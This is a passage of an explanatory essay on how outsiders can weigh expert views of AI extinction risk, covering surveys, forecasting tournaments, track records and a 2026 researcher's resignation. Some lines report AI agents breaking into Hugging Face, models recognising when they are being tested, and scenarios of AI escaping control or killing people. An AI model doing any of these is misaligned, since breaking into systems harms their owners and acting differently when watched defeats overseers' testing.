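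If each of the three prize-winners' opinions counts for 3 to 1 and all three are independent, Hinton and Bengio against LeCun leaves the odds at 3 to 1. If Bengio were only repeating Hinton, their opinions would count as one, and the odds would be even. Nobody thinks Bengio merely repeats Hinton, but the three careers are closely connected. LeCun did postdoctoral research in Hinton's group, and Bengio worked with LeCun at Bell Labs. The right odds are probably somewhere between even and 3 to 1, which is a weak basis for policy.

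Expert estimates are also hard to combine when experts have already taken each other's opinions into account. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Hinton himself puts the danger above 50%. Hinton has explained that he usually gives a lower figure, 10% to 20%, to allow for the opinions of colleagues who worry less. This is sensible, but anyone who then averages his lower figure with LeCun's estimate counts LeCun's opinion twice.

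### A decade of lists and surveys

People arguing about AI risk have been counting experts for years. According to the blogger Scott Alexander, sceptics in 2007 told him to come back when anyone except internet crackpots believed in it. When Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking said they were worried, the sceptics replied that real AI researchers weren't. In *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (Marginal Revolution, May 2015), the writer Ramez Naam made that case by quoting four eminent researchers who weren't worried, including LeCun. Some of the quotations were about something other than risk. Andrew Ng, who had founded Google Brain, Google's AI research group, said few people he talked to thought computers were on a path to consciousness, but an AI could be dangerous without being conscious.

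Alexander published a counter-list on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. He included only full professors with highly cited papers or respected scientists in industry, and only those who had made several strong statements. He found ten living researchers, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, and added two dead ones, Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

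One expert who worries about AI is enough to refute the claim that no real expert does, and Alexander had found several. But his list couldn't show how common the worry was, because he had chosen people who were worried. He also mixed people who feared very capable AI with people who merely expected it. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, thought machines would end human dominance and welcomed the prospect.

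One reader objected that people who believe in powerful AI are more likely to become AI researchers. Alexander answered that if sceptics dismiss AI researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant, they have nobody left to trust. Another reader replied that both dismissals could be correct. That is possible, but it would undermine both groups' confident reassurances as much as their warnings.

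Unlike a list, a survey can measure how common an opinion is. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI and had been one of Naam's four, had one question sent to 193 fellows of the main American AI association. It asked when we would achieve superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 replied. None expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% said never. Etzioni reported the results in *MIT Technology Review* as evidence that experts didn't consider superintelligence a threat to humanity.

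Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni hadn't asked anyone about a threat. He had counted respondents who thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away, including Russell, as unworried because he treated anything that distant as beyond the foreseeable horizon. Russell and Dafoe added that the same answers would have supported a headline saying that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. They also pointed to an earlier survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, which Bostrom had helped to run and which included a question about harm. Only 29 of the 100 responded, and more than half of those gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity.

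Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but stood by the value of his data. The data do show that few of the fellows who replied expected superintelligence soon. Someone can doubt that superintelligence will come soon and still think it is dangerous, just as people worry about the climate in 2060.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organizers confirmed signatures by email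 or personal contact, and no leaders of Meta, where LeCun then worked, had signed. The Center's web page, *Statement on AI Risk*, labels each signatory as an AI scientist or an "other notable figure", so readers can tell a computer science professor from a former diplomat.

The organizers wanted to make extreme risks easier to talk about and to let worried experts see how many others shared their concern. Russell had said years earlier that senior researchers who had shown no public concern were privately taking the danger seriously. If many people were keeping quiet because they thought they were alone, a public list could reveal opinions they already held. But it could also attract people who signed because Hinton had, and an outsider can't tell from the signatures who belongs to which group.

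The 2023 statement showed that outsiders were not the only people who feared extinction from AI. It can't show what most AI researchers think, because nobody counted the people who declined to sign or whom the organizers never asked. It also doesn't give a probability. News articles in 2015 had presented Eric Horvitz of Microsoft as reassuring about AI, although he had said in an interview that even a small chance of such scenarios justified some effort to prepare. He signed the 2023 statement, and could have done so without changing his mind.

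### When the experts stay divided

An outsider could defer to the majority. On global warming, the majority is overwhelming and Anderson's checks support it. On AI, the majority depends on whom a survey includes and how it words its questions. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that a large survey of AI researchers had left out the leading conferences on AI ethics. In Field's survey, most respondents wanted AI researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks, but many also thought such risks were overstated. An outsider who defers to "most experts" can therefore get the answer she wants by choosing the experts or the question.

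Another response is to suspend judgement until the experts agree. That is reasonable for someone who doesn't have to act, but a government that waits is also making a choice. Suspending judgement also doesn't mean assuming that the danger is zero. Suppose a minister can't decide between Hinton, whose range has a midpoint of 15%, and LeCun, whose estimate she treats as zero. If she gives them equal weight, her own estimate is 7.5%. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk is above 1%, she should take it. To refuse, she would have to give LeCun more than 93% of the weight.

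This reasoning is easy to abuse. One reader of Alexander's list compared AI risk to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money by threatening an enormous but very unlikely harm. Ten per cent isn't very unlikely, but Hinton himself says it is a guess. Anyone can raise an average by guessing high, and Yampolskiy's 99.99% would raise it far more than Hinton's figure does. The minister still has to judge whose guesses deserve weight, which she was trying to avoid.

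Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that outsiders weigh the arguments themselves. They take the disagreement among experts as a sign that the field is immature, closer to alchemy than to engineering. They say immaturity usually makes a technology safer. For example, physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter couldn't have built an atomic bomb. But AI companies can produce increasingly capable systems without understanding how they work, which Yudkowsky and Soares compare to physicists setting off larger and larger explosions while still disputing the principles behind them.

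The history of the atomic bomb partly supports them. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues could calculate that it wouldn't. No comparable calculation exists for AI. But disagreement alone is weak evidence that a field is immature, because experts in mature fields also disagree about how people will use a technology, which is part of the argument about AI. If the field is immature, every confident forecast about AI is also less credible, including the one in their book's title.

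They are right that a lack of consensus doesn't show that things are fine. Their advice to judge the arguments is harder to follow, because the arguments still include the esoteric claims that led the committee to call experts. They think the quality of the arguments is mostly obvious, but so do people on the other side, and a reader may just prefer the better writer. They also say that many who dismiss the danger offer little counterargument, which is unfair to LeCun, who gave several reasons in Seoul.

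An outsider can partly decide between two experts by finding the claim on which they disagree, as with Hinton's subgoals and LeCun's gradual progress. The committee could then ask each man what he expects AI systems to do in the next two years that the other does not expect. Outsiders couldn't judge the answers now, but anyone could check them when the time came, as with the predicted eclipse over Santa Fe.

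## Have qualified people forecast AI better than others?

Goldman thought an expert's track record might be an outsider's best evidence, and enough forecasts about AI can now be checked to apply that test. Specialists have been somewhat better than others at predicting what AI would be able to do, but nearly everyone underestimated it, and nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction.

### When experience improves judgement

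The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career finding mistakes in expert judgement, while Gary Klein studied experts with remarkably good intuitions. They set out to map their disagreement in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) and found that they mostly agreed.

As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, even after the training school's results showed that the assessments were almost worthless. Klein studied commanders of fire crews, who usually thought of a single plan, pictured how it would go, and acted on it if they saw no problem. Other researchers found nurses who could spot dangerous infections in newborns before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't at first explain how they did it, and a few of the signs they used were the opposite of the signs of infection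 in adults.

Kahneman and Klein concluded that experience produces this kind of skill under two conditions. The work must have regular patterns, so that what the expert sees is a good guide to what will happen, and the expert must have long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting and medicine have fairly regular patterns, but share prices and long-range politics have almost none, so a person can forecast them for thirty years and become more confident without becoming more accurate. An expert's confidence is therefore a poor guide to their accuracy.

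Some work on AI risk meets both conditions reasonably well. A tester who tries to talk a chatbot into giving forbidden instructions learns within seconds whether a trick worked, and can try hundreds more that week. Such skills may go out of date quickly, because the next model can fail in different ways. Forecasting what AI will be able to do in three years is harder to learn, because a forecaster learns the outcome of few such forecasts in a career. Nobody has had practice at predicting whether an AI far more capable than humans will escape human control.

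Extinction forecasts are also hard to score. Researchers normally score forecasters over many events, checking, for example, whether about one in ten of the events they called 10% likely happened. Extinction can happen only once, so nobody can build up such a record on it. Survival is only weak evidence of who forecasts better. Suppose one expert gives extinction a 10% chance within ten years and another gives it 1%. If the ten years pass safely, the first expert gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second gave it 99%. Someone who began by trusting them equally should then favour the second by only 1.1 to 1. Researchers have therefore tested forecasters on other questions, in the hope that accuracy on those carries over.

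### Asking for a date

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who both worked on the risks of AI, analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts disagreed widely, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from older predictions that had already failed. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away.

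Fifteen to 25 years from 2012 is 2027 to 2037, and those dates look quite reasonable in December 2026, although people often cite this result to show that AI is always twenty years off. Armstrong and Sotala had good evidence that expertise made little difference to the dates people gave, but they couldn't know whether the most recent dates were wrong.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting work, reports that researchers surveyed by Müller and Bostrom gave roughly a 50% chance of human-level AI by the middle of the century, and that later surveys have moved towards earlier dates. The research group AI Impacts has run the largest series of these surveys. Its survey leader writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the group questioned AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The questions in the first three rounds were almost identical,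 according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so changes in the answers mostly reflect changes in opinion or in who replied.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, provided that science continued without major disruption. That date was 13 years earlier than the 2060 forecast from the previous year's round.

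Wording made an even larger difference. The researchers asked other respondents, chosen at random, when machines would be able to take over every human occupation. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so this date should be close to the date for tasks, but it was 2116. People also tended to give later dates when asked how likely a development was by a certain year than when asked in which year it would reach a certain likelihood.

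The answers about extinction were inconsistent in a similar way. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. When the question was about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%. The second number should not be higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could lead to this outcome. The respondents may have been good computer scientists, but many of them were probably making up a number on the spot.

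Even the single date in the headlines depends partly on the analysts. Each respondent gives three years with a probability for each. The analysts then fit a curve to each person's three points and combine thousands of curves into one. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both steps involve judgement.

### Specialists against superforecasters

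These surveys can't separate knowledge of AI from skill at forecasting. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, came closer because it included skilled forecasters without expertise in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and specialists make forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and then try to persuade one another. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his collaborators had given the name "superforecasters" to the most accurate 2% of entrants in an earlier contest they ran for an American intelligence research agency.

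In the tournament's original report, published in 2023, the AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.1%. Months of argument barely narrowed the gap. Some participants later complained that few of their teammates had joined the discussion, and that many of those worried about AI knew little about how it worked.

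By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute compared the forecasts with what had happened. Four of the questions concerned AI. Three were about its scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth asked when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, which happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

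| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off each time. This gives an outsider some reason to trust the specialists more. The Olympiad result alone favours the specialists by 3.7 to 1, and the right figure for all four results is probably not far above that. Multiplying the probabilities in each column would favour them by about 65 to 1, but that calculation assumes the results are independent. They aren't, because language models improved faster than people expected, which pushed up all the scores together.

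The specialists' advantage on AI may also have come more from enthusiasm than from knowledge. Climate specialists forecast green technology less accurately than the superforecasters did. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. The specialists also expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. People who work on a technology may expect it to advance quickly, which would have made the specialists' errors smaller on AI and larger on climate.

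Over all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. Individual forecasters still failed to beat two crude formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Similarly, the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 review of about 20 studies, which Kahneman and Klein describe, found that simple statistics beat clinicians' predictions in almost every case. Many of the 38 questions favored the formulas, though, because they were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or things that change slowly. Combining forecasts helped more than choosing forecasters did, and the median of everyone's forecasts was far more accurate than a typical individual's.

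### The panel's forecasts in 2026

The institute now also runs *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers, along with about 60 superforecasters and a large sample of the American public. The panel began with 339 experts. Because the same people answer repeatedly, the organizers can see who changes their mind and when.

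In the round of April and May 2026, the superforecasters had changed their forecasts the most. Panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale of technologies, where 7 is comparable to the credit card and 8 to electricity. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that in nine months the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters now expected some developments sooner than the experts did. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happened at all, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the superforecasters in 2047. The institute counted a system as artificial general intelligence only if it was commercially available and could beat very good professionals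 in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

One of the panel's forecasts had nearly come true before the survey closed. The testing organization METR measures AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. When the survey opened, the best model could do 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

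The next round was about harm. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Panellists also estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which AI killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, first assuming slow progress up to 2030 and then rapid progress:

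| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that, without either assumption, the experts' figures were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. In the following round, which the institute describes in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the panellists also associated fast progress with a ten-year jump in life expectancy.

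Some of the panel's questions are easy to misread. In an early round, panellists predicted what share of the panel would choose each of three descriptions of AI progress in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported those predicted shares as the probabilities of the three scenarios, but the two can be very different. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a fifth of her colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 20% for "rapid" while thinking it impossible. The institute corrected its report after a reader pointed out the error in a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

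### What had happened by December 2026

The largest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked over 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an important open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by its AI, that solves the Millennium Prize Problem on the equations of fluid flow.

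People close to the subject had disagreed about how soon AI might solve a Millennium problem. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one, perhaps within a year and a half. That June, the Clay institute's president said AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about any of them. Hassabis was much nearer the truth, although a rival company solved one first. Both remarks appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), among the reasons panellists gave for their forecasts. The median expert on the panel gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

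Not all of these low figures were mistakes, because of how the panel's question defined "solved". The Clay institute accepts a solution only if mathematicians generally agree that it is right at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he gave 2027 only 2% for this reason. He gave 2030 a 40% chance, twice the experts' figure, partly because he took Hassabis seriously. Mayland expected more of AI than most of the panel did, but he would look like one of its greatest sceptics if only his 2027 answer were scored.

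Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, compared other forecasts, including his own, with what happened. In the table, FrontierMath tests very hard mathematics and LiveCodeBench Pro tests very hard programming. "AI 2027", published by a group of forecasters in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI improves extremely fast.

| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
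| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI helps with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | Most panellists | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | "AI 2027" | About $65 billion |

Todd's forecasts on the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts less. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and not by much. Advances they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen. Todd had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so this conclusion supports his own earlier view, but anyone can check most of the numbers.

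The errors ran in both directions. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have little effect on employment or the size of the economy by now, and they were right. Forecasts about politics and culture have done worse than forecasts about technology. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed a story that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years up to 2026. Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote "AI 2027", foresaw that programs for predicting text would become chatbots, then systems that write notes to themselves as they reason, then agents that act on their own. He also expected a flood of AI propaganda and an internet divided by ideology, which didn't arrive as he described. The technical forecasts in "AI 2027" are also roughly on course so far, but it predicted that China would bring its AI laboratories under central control by the middle of 2026, and they still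 compete with one another.

### Does the skill carry over to extinction?

The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether the people who forecast AI's progress well in its tournament had similar views about extinction, which an outsider could then adopt. It found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of any of the long-term risks, so the best short-term forecasters were about as worried as the worst.

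That is not very surprising, since predicting a test score and predicting a catastrophe take different knowledge. A person can extend the line on a graph of test scores without knowing how a government would react to an AI that escaped. Hinton's forecast about radiologists went wrong for a similar reason. Nardo argues that politics will increasingly determine what happens with AI, and that the people with the best records of forecasting its technical progress have no special record of forecasting politics.

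AI systems now raise a version of this problem. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, but that researchers still have to find out how quickly this success fades as the questions become less ordinary.

People who underestimated AI's progress did not necessarily underestimate its dangers. Someone could have expected AI to solve a Millennium problem by 2026 and still think it harmless. The panel's experts, however, think catastrophe is several times more likely if progress is rapid. An expert who accepts those estimates and now expects rapid progress should become more worried. Her views would then be consistent, but they could still be wrong, because nobody can test the estimates.

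### Yudkowsky's record

The argument about records becomes more heated when it concerns one person. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Bostrom did the most to develop and popularize the fear of extinction from AI. In 2022 Yudkowsky was saying that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, which frightened many people who respected him. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, advised readers to defer to Yudkowsky no more than to any other smart person who had spent a long time on the subject.

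Ben Garfinkel based this advice on several of Yudkowsky's earlier views. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology that could destroy the planet to arrive by 2010. In 2001 he thought his own small team would build an AI more capable than people, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate he imagined a few programmers in a basement having a crucial insight and producing an AI that would rapidly improve itself. The leading AI systems have instead needed enormous computing power and data. Garfinkel also thought Yudkowsky had treated his early arguments for extinction as far more conclusive than they were. He admitted he had picked unflattering examples and that a full survey would reflect better on Yudkowsky.

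Some readers found the method unfair. Yudkowsky had written on his website that people should treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. One reader said he would be frustrated if someone tried to discredit him with an essay from his schooldays that he had marked as a dumb opinion. Others wanted critics to answer Yudkowsky's arguments instead of assessing him.

Another objection was that judging people by their mistakes rewards those who never say anything bold. On this view, a mixed record is to be expected from anyone working on a new subject, and Yudkowsky had been right about the most important thing, that AI risk deserved attention, long before most people gave it any. Outsiders should therefore rely on him for ideas about what to worry about, but correct for his overconfidence in exact probabilities.

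A second reader replied that exact probabilities matter a great deal to anyone making decisions. Suppose a donor wants to prevent human extinction and is considering research on pandemics. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, that research can save humanity in only one case in 10,000. If the probability is 50%, the research can save humanity in up to half of cases, which makes it 5,000 times as valuable.

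Garfinkel later conceded that he had not properly defended his advice about how much to defer to Yudkowsky and should have explained how he found his examples. He said he would either add caveats to one of them or leave it out. He stood by his view that Yudkowsky tended towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, and that people should discuss the track records of influential thinkers openly. He rejected the comparison with a school essay because, he said, few 20-year-olds start an organization to stop a technology they expect to kill everyone within a decade. He also said that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true.

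The two sides were partly answering different questions, one about whether to listen to Yudkowsky and the other about whether to believe his forecasts. His record is a stronger reason to listen to him than to believe his forecasts. The committee in the invented inquiry might invite him because he notices dangers that others miss, and still give his 99% estimate little weight.

### Pinker, Alexander and "AI 2027"

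In autumn 2026 Scott Alexander and the psychologist Steven Pinker publicly cited each other's records. Alexander, who had compiled the list of worried researchers in 2015, challenged Pinker to a debate. Pinker declined, but argued in writing that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep growing until a machine knows everything, and that any system is good at some problems and bad at others.

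In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) answered that Pinker had doubted since 2019 that AI would get much more intelligent. In 2022 the best models failed simple puzzles, such as how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds one. Alexander predicted that larger models would solve them and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but the next major model did. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and doubted that it would "improve exponentially".

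In November, Pinker (2026) replied in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* by citing "AI 2027", which Alexander had helped to write. In one of its endings, an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker remarked that the authors had called 2027 their most likely year and that it was only about six weeks away.

To his credit, he added that their median dates were somewhat later. The difference matters because a forecaster could give 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less, making 2027 her most likely year even though she was 85% sure it was wrong. The passage Pinker quotes also puts the scenario's deaths in mid-2030, so a safe 2027 wouldn't refute it. The scenario has done well on the pace of progress. Todd cites an estimate by its authors' group that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described.

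Pinker's guesses have done worse. He was wrong about the puzzles, in the same direction as most people. But all his doubts came from one belief about the limits of AI, so they are closer to one mistake than three. They also don't weaken his other arguments. A machine can be excellent at puzzles and have no wish to harm anyone, and Pinker's reasons for expecting that need a separate answer.

### What a few remembered predictions can show

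Opponents choose which predictions to bring up, and this weakens the evidence more than it may seem. Suppose a critic quotes three failed predictions by a public figure. If the critic had picked the three at random, they would be quite damaging. Someone who is right three times in four would get all three wrong only once in 64 tries, and someone who is right half the time would do so once in eight, so three failures would be eight times as likely from the worse forecaster. But if the figure has made 40 predictions and the critic searched them for failures, the better forecaster would have made about ten mistakes and the worse one about twenty. The critic could almost certainly find three in either case, so finding them is almost no evidence of which kind of forecaster the figure is.

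Searching for a forecaster's failures can still be useful if the critic picks predictions for their importance, as Garfinkel tried to do, or if the forecaster never admits to failures. But it is better to agree on the test beforehand. Yudkowsky had done this with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, who described their bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They bet on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more, and Christiano put it at 8%.

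Christiano also suggested how much the result should count. If they had begun with equal weight and AI won gold, Yudkowsky should get twice Christiano's weight, because he had thought it twice as likely. If it didn't, Christiano should get 1.1 times Yudkowsky's weight, which is 92% divided by 84%. AI reached the gold-medal standard, so the first case applies. Christiano thought it would be just as reasonable not to change the weights much, since neither of them had considered the question very carefully.

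## Should people who work at AI companies be trusted more or less?

Anyone could check who won the Olympiad bet because the results were public, but much of what people want to know about AI risk is not public. Only a company's staff can see how an unreleased model behaves, or what a manager did with a warning about it. That access is a reason to trust insiders more than other people, but the company also pays them, often partly in shares, which is a reason to trust them less. In September 2026, a resignation started an international argument about which reason matters more.

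### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He thought their safety work was inadequate given the pressure the companies were under, but *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

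Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The pseudonymous blogger paddo reports in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN five days later that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

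Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, resigned with a very similar warning that drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic's safeguards team drew about a million views in February 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reports those figures in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* and counts at least four earlier warnings from more senior people since 2023. Politicians responded to Coxon's warning this time. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, an independent, promised a bill to pause AI development.

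Critics soon attacked Coxon himself. Some called him an entry-level employee, and others claimed he had been at Anthropic for only six weeks. Coxon told Axios it was four months, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defended him, despite thinking extinction by 2030 is an absurd fantasy. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, wrote that the false claims about Coxon's time at Anthropic might have come from an inaccurate AI-generated profile. He also thought it was ridiculous to call someone with over two years on a technical team at OpenAI "entry-level", and saw no real evidence for a thread portraying Coxon as a Democratic operative.

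Fortune's headline described what Coxon had seen in three years "at the lab", meaning Anthropic, but he spent most of those years at OpenAI. This correction is awkward for his supporters because it means he is a better witness to OpenAI's practices than to those of Anthropic, the company he resigned from.

### Why reach is no evidence of truth

Lichtenberg partly attributes the size of the audience to what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily it comes to mind. As a warning spreads, the danger comes to mind more easily and seems more likely, so more people repeat the warning. Journalists then cover it because everyone is talking about it. This process works equally well for true and false warnings, and none of the people involved needs to have learned anything new about AI.

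Careful people can produce a similar result through what economists call an information cascade. Suppose many people start with even odds on a claim, and each gets a private hint that is right two times in three. They decide one after another whether to share the claim, and each can see what the earlier ones did. If the first two share it, their hints put the odds at 4 to 1 in its favour. A third person whose hint points the other way halves those odds to 2 to 1, so she still shares it. Everyone after her reasons the same way, and a million shares then contain no more evidence than the first two. If the claim is false, there is a one in nine chance that the first two people both get misleading hints, and then everyone shares it.

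Coxon's posts had about 28 times as many views as Leike's by 13 September, but this doesn't make Coxon more credible. His timing was better, because by September 2026 most Americans opposed the rapid building of data centres, and OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, which gave people something concrete to picture. Public mood can't be the whole explanation, because opinion on data centres was already turning when Sharma resigned. Coxon also prepared his announcement. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before his first post, which paddo takes as a sign that he had briefed the paper in advance. That is normal for anyone who leaves with a message, and it doesn't affect whether the message is true.

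In paddo's view, the thread spread because Coxon's colleagues confirmed it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called this a preference cascade, in which people admit a belief they already held because others are admitting it. The organizers of the 2023 statement on extinction had hoped for something similar. This cascade showed what people at AI companies believe, but it didn't show what AI will do.

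### Witness and forecaster

Marcus wrote that some of Coxon's thread was true and some speculative, and that Coxon was in a position to speak to some of it, but the rest was outside his expertise. Coxon had worked at both companies, so he could presumably report what their staff commonly think. Marcus saw less reason to believe that people at these companies understand how the world works beyond their technical subject.

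Coxon's claims can be sorted in this way:

| Claim | What his job adds | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues believe AI could kill everyone by 2030 | He talked to them | Hubinger agreed, but gave a ten-year period |
| Executives express more fear in private than in public | He heard some of them | Little that outsiders can check |
| Models often know that someone is testing them | He worked with them daily | Outside testers can look for it |
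| Neither company is acting responsibly | He saw some of their conduct | He gave few particulars |
| AI could actually kill everyone | Some knowledge of how fast models improve | Qualified people disagree widely |

The committee in the invented inquiry should probably believe the first claim, but it can't learn from Coxon how many colleagues feel this way. A witness can report only his own conversations, and frightened people may have sought each other out. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The letter shows widespread concern, but someone could sign it without expecting extinction.

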